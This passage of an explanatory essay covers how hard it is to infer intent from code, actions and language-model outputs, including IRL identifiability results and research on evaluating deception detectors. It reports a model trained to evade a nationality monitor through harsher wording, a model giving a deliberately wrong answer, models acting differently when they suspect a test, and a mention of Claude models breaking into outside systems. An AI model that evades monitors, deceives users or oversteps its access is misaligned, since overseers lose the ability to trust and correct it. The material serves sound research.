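| Need: why the change was necessary | 34 | issues 39, pull requests 28, commit messages 14, code files 5 |
| Alternatives: solutions discussed but not used | 9 | issues 12, pull requests 5, code reviews 3 |
| Selected alternative: the option chosen | 4 | code reviews 3, pull requests 2, issues 1 |
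| Validation: evidence that the change works | 2 | pull requests 4 |
| Side effects: effects the change had to avoid | 2 | pull requests 1, code reviews 1 |
| Maturity stage: how finished the change is | 1 | issues 1 |

No sentence mentioned constraints on the change or its dependencies.

Developers almost always recorded what they were doing, but for 29 of the 63 commits they left no record of why it was necessary. Only 10 commit messages explained the need for the change. Code files were even less useful, containing only 5 of the 86 sentences about needs, although the researchers counted only comments attached to the changed parts. The sample is small and leaves out chats and mailing lists, where developers may have explained more. Some changes may also have seemed too obvious to explain.

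One commit in OkHttp, a library that Java programs use to communicate over the web, removed support for ALPN, which lets a program tell a server which protocols it can use. The commit message stated the change but gave no reason. A comment in the changed file mentioned that Android 4.4 had a concurrency bug, a fault that appears when several parts of a program run at once. The rest of the explanation was in two issues, which described how a call used for ALPN was unsafe under those conditions and could crash the whole app. One of the issues also recorded workarounds that the developers had considered while they waited for a fixed version of Android to become widespread.

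Someone who saw only the deleted lines could reasonably have guessed that nobody used the feature, or that a newer one had replaced it. The true reason affects what maintainers should do later, because if they removed ALPN over a bug in Android 4.4, they might want to restore it once few people use that version.

### A tool that collects reasons

Sun and colleagues also built Argus, a tool that uses a language model to gather this scattered material. It collects the texts linked to a commit, labels the sentences that express a goal, a need or an alternative, and writes a short summary of each. They developed it on 13 of the commits and tested it on the other 50, using OpenAI's o4-mini.

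Argus found 164 of the 176 labels that the human readers had assigned, a recall of 93.2%. It also assigned 155 labels that the readers had not, so its precision was 51.4%. Precision was highest for goals, at 76.6%, compared with 39.2% for needs and 15.4% for alternatives.

Many of the wrong labels went to sentences that sounded like reasons. In the OkHttp discussion, somebody proposed a workaround, and Argus labeled it an alternative to the change. According to the next message, the app already contained this workaround, so it had nothing to do with the decision. In another case, the developers had removed an unnecessary package while tidying up, but Argus took a complaint about missing log entries from a linked discussion and labeled it the need for the change.

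These mistakes carried over into the summaries. Sun and colleagues scored Argus's summaries of needs for 33 commits, and 9 of them described a need where the readers had found none. The same problem occurred in 9 of 14 summaries of alternatives. A maintainer who read only the summaries couldn't tell the mistaken ones from the accurate ones.

Newer models given the same instructions had about the same recall, but precision fell to 42.3% for GPT-5.2 and 29.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Rewriting the instructions for each model raised precision to 52.4% and 32.9%. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may read too much into sentences about the surrounding code. Their evidence is limited, but the explanation is plausible, since a model with more knowledge could probably think of a reason for almost anything.

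Argus receives the code change, but it finds the reasons in what people wrote in issues, pull requests, reviews and comments. Its high recall shows that a model can find most of the reasons people recorded, but doesn't show that a model can infer reasons from code. For the 29 commits without a recorded need, there was no written reason for it to find.

Even the answers counted as correct are only the reasons developers gave. A developer may write "simplify the code" when the real motive was to get rid of a colleague's design. The two human readers also disagreed fairly often at first about which sentences expressed which kind of reason. Their agreement rose from 0.58 to 0.79 as they refined their rules, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

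### A plausible reason may not be the true one

In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models for the reasons behind 100 design decisions without giving them the original discussions. The decisions came from Stack Overflow and GitHub, two websites where programmers discuss their work. The models produced between 63% and 72% of the arguments that human experts had given, but only about 27% of the models' arguments matched an expert's.

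The researchers judged most of the extra arguments helpful and only 2% to 3% of the arguments potentially misleading. The five models, which included GPT-4, are several generations old, and a current model might match more of the experts' reasons. But better knowledge of software wouldn't remove the problem. A sound decision often has ten good arguments in its favour, and its author may have thought of two. The other eight are useful to someone deciding whether to adopt the same design, but they mislead someone trying to find out why the author adopted it.

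How far the code can help depends on how much more likely one reason was than another to produce it. In terms of odds,

odds after reading the code = odds before × P(code | reason A) / P(code | reason B).

Suppose half of all programmers who had a 36-second lock in mind would write 37, but only one in 200 of those guessing would, since people who guess tend to choose round numbers. A programmer with the lock in mind is then 100 times as likely to write 37 as one who is guessing. Even if guessing is 20 times as common as having the lock in mind, a 37 in the code makes the odds 5 to 1 in favour of the lock. So code can provide evidence about reasons. But the reader also has to know that the lock lasts 36 seconds, which the function doesn't mention, and would still be wrong about one time in six.

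When people dispute whether something is a bug or a feature, the code is often about equally likely whether or not the behavior was intended. One question in LaToza and Myers's survey was whether missing null checks were intentional. A null check tests that a value exists before the program uses it. An author would leave the check out if they had good reason to think the value would always exist, or if they never thought about it. The code is the same in both cases, so reading it hardly changes the odds that the omission was intentional.

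Ko and colleagues saw developers face this problem when a variable had a value that looked wrong. To find out whether the designer had deliberately ignored the value or overlooked it, the developers looked through the change history, searched old bug reports or asked the author. The right repair depends on the answer, because "correcting" something intentional can break whatever relies on it.

It is even harder to tell an accident from malice. Imagine that a reviewer finds this line in a login program written in C:

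```c
if (user->role = ADMIN)
```

In C, `==` compares two values and `=` changes the first to match the second. A line with `=` in place of `==` can look like a check that the user is an administrator but actually make the user one. Programmers have made this mistake by accident for decades, so someone planting a backdoor could write the same line deliberately and expect it to pass as an error. The better the attacker is at imitating ordinary mistakes, the harder it is to tell from the line who wrote it and why.

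An author asked about a missing null check usually has no reason to lie, but an attacker would call the missing equals sign a mistake. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as whether the author's mistakes all weaken security, or whether anyone exploited the flaw before it became public. The fix is the same either way, but what the company should do about the author and the author's other code depends on whether the flaw was deliberate.

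### From a wish to a specification

The same gap exists in the other direction, when someone knows what they want and needs a program to do it. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does. In *Intent Formalization* (March 2026), he argues that AI has made this gap much more important, because models write code faster than people can check it and many users accept the code without reading it.

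His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, a typical model writes a function that keeps one copy of each number and returns `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. But the user may have wanted to remove every number that occurs more than once, which is also a reasonable reading of the request and gives `[1, 3, 4]`.

Lahiri proposes that models should also help write checkable specifications. For the second reading, his specification requires that every number in the result occur exactly once in the original list, and that every number occurring exactly once in the original be in the result. This rules out the wrong reading but would also accept `[1, 1, 3, 4]`, because it doesn't forbid repeated numbers in the result. Specifications can be wrong in the same ways as programs, and as Lahiri says, only the user can ultimately confirm that one is right.

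Lahiri describes two measures that can catch some errors. A specification is sound, relative to a set of tests, if it accepts every correct output in them. Its completeness is the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects. Suppose we alter the correct output `[1, 3, 4]` to `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, `[1, 3]` and `[1, 1, 3, 4]`. Lahiri's condition is sound on this test, but it rejects only the first two alterations, so its completeness is 2/3. In another case, expert reviewers had rated a specification for finding the common elements of two lists as strong, but an automatic check of this kind showed that the specification would always accept an empty list. Both measures depend on the tests, though, and someone who knows what the user wants has to supply the correct outputs.

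To find out what a user wants, a system called TiCoder has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. For example, it might ask whether the common elements of `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` should be `[2, 2]`. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep repeated elements. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it.

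TiCoder works because the person who wants the code is there to answer its questions, whereas the author of the login function may have left years ago. But it asks only about differences between the candidate programs. If the model misunderstands the request in the same way every time, all the programs behave the same way and TiCoder never asks about the misunderstanding.

Descriptions in ordinary language can also add information that a program's behaviour lacks. Daikon, an older tool, records a program's runs and reports conditions that always held, but if the program has a bug, those runs include the buggy behaviour. Models that wrote conditions from descriptions of what the code should do caught about one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection of Java programs, including some that Daikon missed.

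Lahiri lists changes to existing programs among the open problems. Most programming consists of such changes, and a request like "add caching" doesn't specify the many things that should stay the same. These have to be inferred from the existing code and tests, which record only what earlier programmers chose, not why. If a user once approved a test that the login function waits at least 37 seconds, an agent that later speeds up the program will keep that wait, whether or not the partner still locks accounts.

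## Why do actions not determine goals?

The 37-second wait is one small piece of behaviour, but an observer couldn't work out an agent's goal even from its complete policy alone, meaning what it would do in every situation it could meet. An agent's actions depend on what it wants, what it believes and how competently it acts, and different combinations of these can produce the same actions.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to infer an agent's goal from its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to every step an agent could take, and searches for a policy that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, searching for the reward function that a given policy optimizes. Here the reward function represents the agent's goal, which may differ from any reward developers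 used to train it.

Inverse reinforcement learning can be used to teach machines a skill from an expert's example, or to find out what a natural system is optimizing (Ng and Russell, 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that such uses set different standards for the inferred reward function. A car that learns from an expert driver needs a reward function that leads to good driving, even if the expert didn't have that goal, but an observer who wants to know the driver's motives needs the reward function the driver actually has.

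### Many goals for one policy

In the standard setting, an agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, moves to a new state *s*′ with a probability that depends on the environment, and receives the reward R(*s*, *a*, *s*′). A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

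Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In every state, the policy's action must lead to at least as much expected total reward as any other action. A reward function that is zero everywhere always meets this condition, because every policy gets zero reward. So whatever an agent does, it might have no preferences at all.

To avoid such answers, they suggested picking the reward function that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the behaviour doesn't show that the margin was wide.

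An agent that takes the left of two doors 20 times in a row may not prefer that door. It could be indifferent between them and have a habit of going left. Inferring a preference from the streak assumes that indifferent agents choose at random, as if by tossing a coin, in which case the chance of such a streak would be about one in a million.

Rewards that aren't zero can also be impossible to tell apart. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a formula for changing a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. Give every state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and let the new reward be

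R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

This works because the added terms cancel. Arriving in *s*′ adds γΦ(*s*′) to the total, and leaving it on the next step subtracts the same amount. Over a whole journey, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent's actions don't affect.

Engineers use such changes to help agents learn faster, which is called reward shaping. A lecture by Klassen (2016), which has the same title as the paper, gives an example of how shaping can go wrong. A cyclist has to ride along a row of positions to a goal. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To encourage progress, an engineer adds a bonus of 3 points for every step towards the goal. The cyclist now gains 2 points for each step forward and loses 1 for each step back, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Something similar happened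 in a 1998 experiment, where a simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

A potential that rises by 3 with each position fixes this. It adds 3 to the reward for each step forward and subtracts 3 for each step back, so riding back and forth loses 2 per round trip, as it did originally.

If both ride optimally, an observer therefore can't distinguish a cyclist who cares only about arriving from one who also enjoys every bit of progress and dislikes every setback just as much. The formula holds in all environments, so watching them on new routes wouldn't help. We could reasonably say that the cyclists have the same goal and that the two reward functions describe it differently.

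Other kinds of ambiguity do affect what an agent does later. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) analyses one that arises when an action has several possible outcomes. Only the action's average reward affects the choice, so an observer can't tell which outcome the agent wanted.

Suppose a program can retry a login or give up, and a retry succeeds 60% of the time. An ordinary user's program gets a reward of 1 for a successful login and 0 for a failure. A tester's program, which collects failures, gets 1.5 for a failure and 0 for a success. A retry is worth 0.6 on average to each program and giving up is worth 0.3, so both retry even though their goals are opposite. If the server improves and retries succeed 90% of the time, a retry is worth 0.9 to the user's program but only 0.15 to the tester's, so the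 user's program still retries and the tester's gives up.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the probabilities in a new environment differ from those in the old one, a reward function that perfectly fits the old behaviour can imply any average reward. This ambiguity is harmless when the aim is only to find a good policy for the original environment, but it matters for predicting what the agent will do after the environment changes.

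### When the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. People often aren't, because they forget things, misjudge risks and put off unpleasant tasks. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner *p*. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(R).

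Suppose someone takes tea from a drinks machine every morning and never coffee. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit:

- a rational planner with a reward for tea, which describes someone who likes tea and gets it;
- a planner that always does the worst thing for its reward, with a penalty for tea, which describes someone who hates tea and is perfectly bad at avoiding it;
- a planner that picks tea regardless of the reward, with a reward of zero, which describes someone with a fixed habit and no preference.

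An assistant trying to help this person should keep the machine stocked with tea, hide the tea or do nothing, depending on which pair of planner and reward is right. Similar pairs exist for any policy, however complicated. For example, a rational planner will produce the policy if the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for everything else. Any reward function fits any policy if the planner can vary, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour anyway.

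Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy and can predict every action, so more observation would provide no new information.

The perverse tea drinker is far-fetched, but two sensible people with opposite goals can also take the same action if their beliefs differ. In an example from the paper, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two missing tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls the bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

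We could learn more by watching Alice when she already knows Bob's cards. But according to the paper, we would then be relying on many assumptions we make about people without noticing.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Someone who has seen most of a function's outputs can often guess the rest by preferring simple rules. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the same preference doesn't rule out the possibility that a person who always picks tea hates it.

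They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Suppose the simplest planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour take a million bits to describe together. The proof then has three steps:

1. Applying that planner to that reward gives the person's policy. A program that outputs the policy therefore needs only slightly more than a million bits.
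2. A short extra instruction, "produce this policy whatever the reward is", turns the policy into a fixed habit with no preferences. Other short instructions turn it into the rational pair that rewards whatever the person does, or into the perverse pair that penalizes it.
3. If all the extra instructions take at most 200 bits, each of these empty explanations is within 200 bits of the simplest explanation possible.

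A similar argument applies to any explanation and its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and makes the description only slightly longer. So if a detailed account of a person's desires and biases fits their behaviour, an account with the opposite desires and a reversed planner fits equally well and is about as simple.

The proof assumes a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. They are short in ordinary languages, but someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation has the code "0" and all others are very long. The paper also counts two explanations as similarly simple if their lengths differ by no more than a chosen small number of bits, but even a small difference in length can mean a large difference in probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, as is usual in this theory, an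 explanation 20 bits longer than another is about a million times less likely.

A preference for simplicity could therefore favour a sensible explanation quite strongly over its opposite. But the size and direction of such a small difference would depend on the details of the language. The person's actions could not confirm or correct the result, because both explanations predict the same actions.

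Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the empty explanations are simple. They also argue that the correct one is complex, but present this as a conjecture. A full account of human irrationality would need a great deal of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their own minds, so any account must include judgements that don't come from the behaviour. The conjecture seems plausible, and if it is right, preferring simplicity would favour the empty explanations over the correct one.

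Yet people infer each other's wishes all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation. For instance, we assume that someone who runs for a bus and swears when it leaves wanted to catch it.

### Tea nine times in ten

Most research in the field makes a milder assumption than perfect rationality, in which the agent usually chooses the better option but sometimes makes mistakes. The standard version is the softmax rule, which for a choice between tea and coffee gives

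P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*v*)).

Here *v* is how much more the agent values tea than coffee, and β measures how reliably the agent acts on its preferences. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the option it prefers.

Suppose an agent picks tea 9 times in 10. Then e^(β*v*) is 9, so β*v* = ln 9, or about 2.2. The choices determine this product but not the two numbers in it. The agent could have a strong preference and act on it unreliably, or a weak preference and act on it reliably. Observing more choices between tea and coffee would not show which, no matter how many we observed.

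The difference would matter if a café had one tea bag left and two customers who each choose tea 9 times in 10, because one of them might be far more disappointed with coffee than the other.

An observer could try changing the offer, for example by adding a cash bonus to the coffee. If the bonus is worth 1 to the agent, on the same scale as *v*, the rule predicts:

| Preference for tea (*v*) | Reliability (β) | Picks tea normally | Picks tea when coffee has the bonus |
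|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 90% | 88% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 90% | almost never |
| −1 | −2.2 | 90% | 99% |

The last agent prefers coffee but tends to choose the worse option, so improving the coffee makes it pick tea even more often.

The bonus separates all four agents only because we assumed that they all like money to the same degree. An agent that prefers coffee, dislikes money and tends to choose the worse option would take tea half the time, like the agent in the second row. We also assumed that β stays the same when the bonus is added. If a customer paid more attention once money was involved, they would choose more reliably, and the observer would misjudge their original preference.

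### What an assumption about rationality buys

If an observer knows β, the tea drinker's choices do reveal the strength of the preference. With β = 2.2, *v* must be 1. This is possible because the softmax rule makes mistakes rarer as the preference gets stronger. A perfectly rational agent would take tea every time whether it slightly preferred tea or couldn't stand coffee, so its choices wouldn't reveal how strong the preference was.

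In tasks with many steps, knowing β still doesn't determine the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that a version of the softmax rule for such tasks leaves one number per state undetermined. If an environment has ten states with four actions in each, and the reward depends on both the state and the action, the reward function contains 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth.

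The ten missing numbers reflect uncertainty about the agent's motives. An agent may take an action for its immediate reward or because it leads to a better position later, and one policy doesn't show which. Cao and colleagues prove that seeing the same goal pursued in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, is usually enough to tell them apart. This determines the reward function except for a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect behaviour.

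These results depend on the agent following the assumed rule. Someone might set an alarm for six every night and switch it off every morning. If we assume that people make no systematic mistakes, we have to infer that this person enjoys being woken briefly at six. If we assume instead that people give too much weight to the present, we would infer that this person wants to get up early but fails to, and that putting the alarm across the room might help.

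Researchers have built this tendency and others, such as dislike of risk, into their models, and have also tried to learn people's biases from data. Skalse and Abate think that no model of human behaviour will be free of error, because a complete one would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. They cite experiments in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a less wrong model led to smaller ones. So an assumption about rationality lets researchers infer a goal, but they may be confident in a wrong one that fits the observed choices perfectly well.

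### Watching an agent in many environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the assumption that the agent is perfectly rational and change its surroundings instead. Some ambiguity about the agent's rewards will remain after any experiment, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what a rational agent does. The rest of the ambiguity comes from seeing too little of the agent's behavior, and a well-chosen experiment can reduce it.

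One example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like another square, *y*, and pass through it whenever this doesn't make the journey longer. The experimenter moves the walls and watches again. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that it values *y*. In another, where *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, it goes to *y* instead of *x*.

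This last choice gives a rough measure of how much the agent likes *y*. Suppose γ is 0.8, *x* is exactly 11 steps away and *y* exactly 4, and the agent can stay on either square once it arrives. If it chooses *y*, then *y* is worth at least 0.8^7 (about 21%) as much to it as *x*.

An experimenter with complete control over the environment can find the whole reward function this way. The first experiments offer the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until only the best and worst states remain. Later experiments offer a choice between staying in some other state and gambling between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best state, the other state's reward is 30% of the way from the worst state's reward to the best's. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of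 the precision. For 1,000 states and a precision of one part in a thousand, about 30 environments would be enough.

Richens and colleagues used similar bets to extract an agent's predictions about the world. In their case the experimenter knows the goal and infers the agent's probabilities, whereas here the experimenter sets the probabilities and infers the goal. Neither method works if the goal and the probabilities are both unknown.

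Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add or remove walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts to infer these values was off by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes chosen to be as informative as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random.

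Changing the environment therefore reveals a great deal about an agent's goal, provided that the agent is rational, understands each new environment and keeps the same goal. The experiments can't establish that the agent is rational, because an agent that had the opposite goal and always did the worst thing for it would take the same path as the rational agent through every maze, and an agent with no preferences could too. Experimenters can also seldom change a person's surroundings at will, but they have much more freedom with language models, and experiments on models' motives use that freedom.

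### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Knowing what an agent wants may still not be enough to predict what it will do somewhere new. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI has a world model, a set of beliefs about how each part of its environment affects the others, and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the observer knows how the AI measures success and has unlimited data about its decisions and their results, and that the AI is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where it was trained.

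In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. The patients are of five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is. The observer sees only the patient's blood pressure, the treatment and whether the patient recovers. Now the AI starts treating patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Here are two world models that it might have:

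| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Recovers in training with | Recovers with the second drug, model 1 | Recovers with the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | B | B | B |
| 2 | poor | B | neither | A |
| 3 | poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | good | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | poor | neither | B | A |

Both models fit everything that happened in training, where B cured three of the five types and A cured two, so the AI would have prescribed B under either model. With the second drug, model 1 predicts that B will cure four types and A only one, so the AI should continue with B. Model 2 predicts that A will cure four types and B only two, so the AI should switch to A. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has seen every decision it made in training still can't predict which treatment it will choose.

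Bellot and colleagues derive a bound that shows when such predictions are possible. It concerns the gap between the expected utility of two decisions according to the AI's own model. For B and A in this example, the smallest possible gap is

P(good pressure and recovery with B) − P(good pressure and recovery with A) − P(poor pressure).

Patients who already had good blood pressure will respond as before, so the data determine what happens to them. For everyone else, the formula uses the worst case for B, in which A cures them all and B cures none. If the result is still above zero, the AI must prefer B, whatever its world model is. If it isn't, then under at least one world model that fits all the data, A is at least as good as B. When the AI also has information about the individual patient, the formula is more complicated, but the idea is the same.

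In the example, the result is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Swapping the treatments gives −0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice. But suppose that 90% of patients in training had good blood pressure, and that the share of all patients who had good pressure and recovered was 80% with B and 20% with A. The result would be 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the observer could be sure the AI would not choose A. Predictions are safest when the new situation was already common in the old environment.

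The observer can infer even less if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but the observer has no idea how. The smallest possible gap is then always −1, and no amount of past behaviour rules anything out. Data from several environments can narrow the range, as they did for the agent in the maze.

These bounds allow for every world model that fits the data, including ones few doctors would believe, such as a model in which a blood pressure drug makes treatment A cure every patient whose blood pressure used to be poor. An observer who can justify excluding such models will get a narrower range, and Bellot and colleagues show how some assumptions narrow it. But the assumptions have to match what the AI believes, which may differ from what doctors believe.

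Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour even when the environment stays the same. Suppose an AI counts as intending to be fair if its world model predicts that its decisions would lead to equally good results for the same people had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is consistent with perfect fairness in this sense, so an observer could never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI meant to be unfair. They also prove that behaviour can never show that the AI is close to fair.

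The bounds get weaker if the goal is also uncertain. The medical AI may have learned its own measure of health, which usually agrees with the test result that doctors record. If that measure counts at least 90% of the patients who pass the test as healthy, B's guaranteed minimum advantage over A drops from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the minimum drops to −1, the same as with no data.

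## What makes intent harder to attribute to a language model?

People can infer each other's goals without considering every belief that could explain the same actions, because beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another. Someone who knows two of them can often work out the third. If a man who wants milk walks past his fridge and goes to the shop, he probably believes the fridge has none. A man who knows he has milk at home but goes to the shop anyway probably wants something else.

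Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, call this the intentional triad. With animals, we can usually take the desires for granted, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain most of what they do. A dog that approaches a plate of food only after its owner has left the room probably believes that nobody is watching.

An observer often doesn't know two parts of the triad for a language model, its drives and its beliefs. Nobody knows what drives a model has, or whether it has any. Training reduces the model's loss, but it doesn't follow that the model wants a low loss. Evolution similarly favours animals that leave many descendants, but animals don't seem to think about that. A model's beliefs are also much less stable than an animal's, because one sentence in the prompt can change them.

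Even a model's actions are harder to interpret than a person's. We often catch people lying because they do something that contradicts what they said, like a man who tells us the fridge is full and then goes out for milk. But in an ordinary conversation, a model only writes text. If it claims one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, we have no obvious way to tell which one it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest that coding agents may be better subjects, since an agent's changes to a program can contradict its report of them. This would make the actions easier to interpret, but we still wouldn't know the agent's drives.

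### Why examples of deception are hard to label

Smith and colleagues were trying to evaluate deception detectors, such as probes that predict from a model's activations whether it is being deceptive. They were interested in strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. But the right label depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which researchers can't easily establish.

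Misleading behaviour doesn't always involve a plan to mislead. A stick insect's body shape deceives predators. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without thinking about what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs does think about what the opponent believes, and would act differently if the opponent had already seen the cards. We could test the dog similarly by checking whether it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical.

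In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write summaries of loan applications, which a second copy of the model used to make decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have been hiding its reasons, or training may have given it a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is the more likely explanation because the task was so narrow, but they say further experiments would be needed.

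Researchers could avoid questions about goals by looking for known falsehoods, meaning statements that contradict what the model believes, but they would still need to know its beliefs. They could also build a model organism by training a model on documents that describe some false claim as true, then rewarding it for denying the claim. But this training doesn't always implant the belief. To check whether it did, researchers have to use the same methods as on any other model, and these work less well on a model that has learned to hide what it believes.

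### Role-play, instructions and tests

Much of the research on deception puts models in fictional situations, because assistants rarely deceive people in ordinary ones. In an example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, and also described its own rigid posture and steady voice.

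MASK would label this answer dishonest. But the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction, and an author who writes dialogue for a liar isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it very often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer, but it seldom gave these answers for prompts from real users. However, the question may have raised a suspicion that the model didn't have during the role-play.

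A prompt can also change what a model believes. After the MASK scenarios, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. But when the system prompt said that Gemini was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get the model to say anything else. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. The researchers conclude that the prompt saying it was Qwen had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie. So a researcher who establishes a model's belief in one conversation can't assume that the model will still hold it in the next.

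Models may also mislead because they are trying to follow an ambiguous instruction. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses and says that a correct answer will help them build a biological weapon, while a wrong one will make the project fail. The user also demands that the reply be only a single letter. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter alone looks like a lie told to prevent harm, but the explanation would be a strange thing to tell someone it was trying to fool. Gemma may instead have given the wrong letter as the closest thing to a refusal that the format allowed. Smith and colleagues also allow that it may have tried to deceive the user but been unable to suppress its usual disclaimer.

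A model that recognizes a test may do what it thinks the testers want, and may act differently when it believes the consequences are real. It can also mistake a real situation for a test, a possibility central to Anthropic's revised account of how Claude models broke into outside systems in 2026.

### Four mistakes about deceptive outputs

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that states whether it will trade on insider information and whether it will admit this to the user, deciding each statement by a separate coin toss. A quarter of the time, it says that it will make the trade and hide it. Someone who judged only by outputs would call the program deceitful in those cases, but the second toss doesn't depend on the first or on what the user will believe.

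He describes four mistakes that researchers can make about language models for similar reasons, and he tested each on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Both models have public weights, so he could measure the probability a model gave to each answer before the software selected one.

**Deferred commitment** means treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made the choice. Suppose we ask a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several questions later, we ask for the number and it answers 7. Now suppose we repeat the game many times. The software always selects the most probable token until the final answer, which it selects at random according to the model's probabilities. The games are identical up to that point, but one may end with 7 and another with 3. The model can't have chosen 7 in the first game and 3 in the second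 before it wrote "DONE", because the games were still identical then.

In Shkolnikov's version, the models had to choose secretly from ten numbered options, and their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt told a model its secret choice, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so the models could keep to a choice once one was established. Earlier researchers had asked models about their secret choice at several points in a game and interpreted the changing answers as changing beliefs. Shkolnikov found similar changes when no choice had been established, but almost none when one had.

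This argument applies to models that write nothing down before replying. A model that wrote "I'll pick 7" in its chain of thought would have made a choice it could report in later answers, as long as that text remained available to it.

**Selection misattribution** means assuming that a model preferred whatever answer it gave. Shkolnikov showed the models a log of twenty events and asked questions such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The models gave some false answers even though they had assigned a higher probability to the true one, because the software chose between answers at random and sometimes picked the less likely one. For most questions, the software's settings ruled out the false answer. For the rest, about one answer in five was false.

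Random sampling could easily explain a single false "no". It is a less convincing explanation for an agent that consistently hides something over a long task, since the software would have to select many unlikely answers that happened to fit together. But one random lie can have lasting effects, because it becomes part of the text that the model continues.

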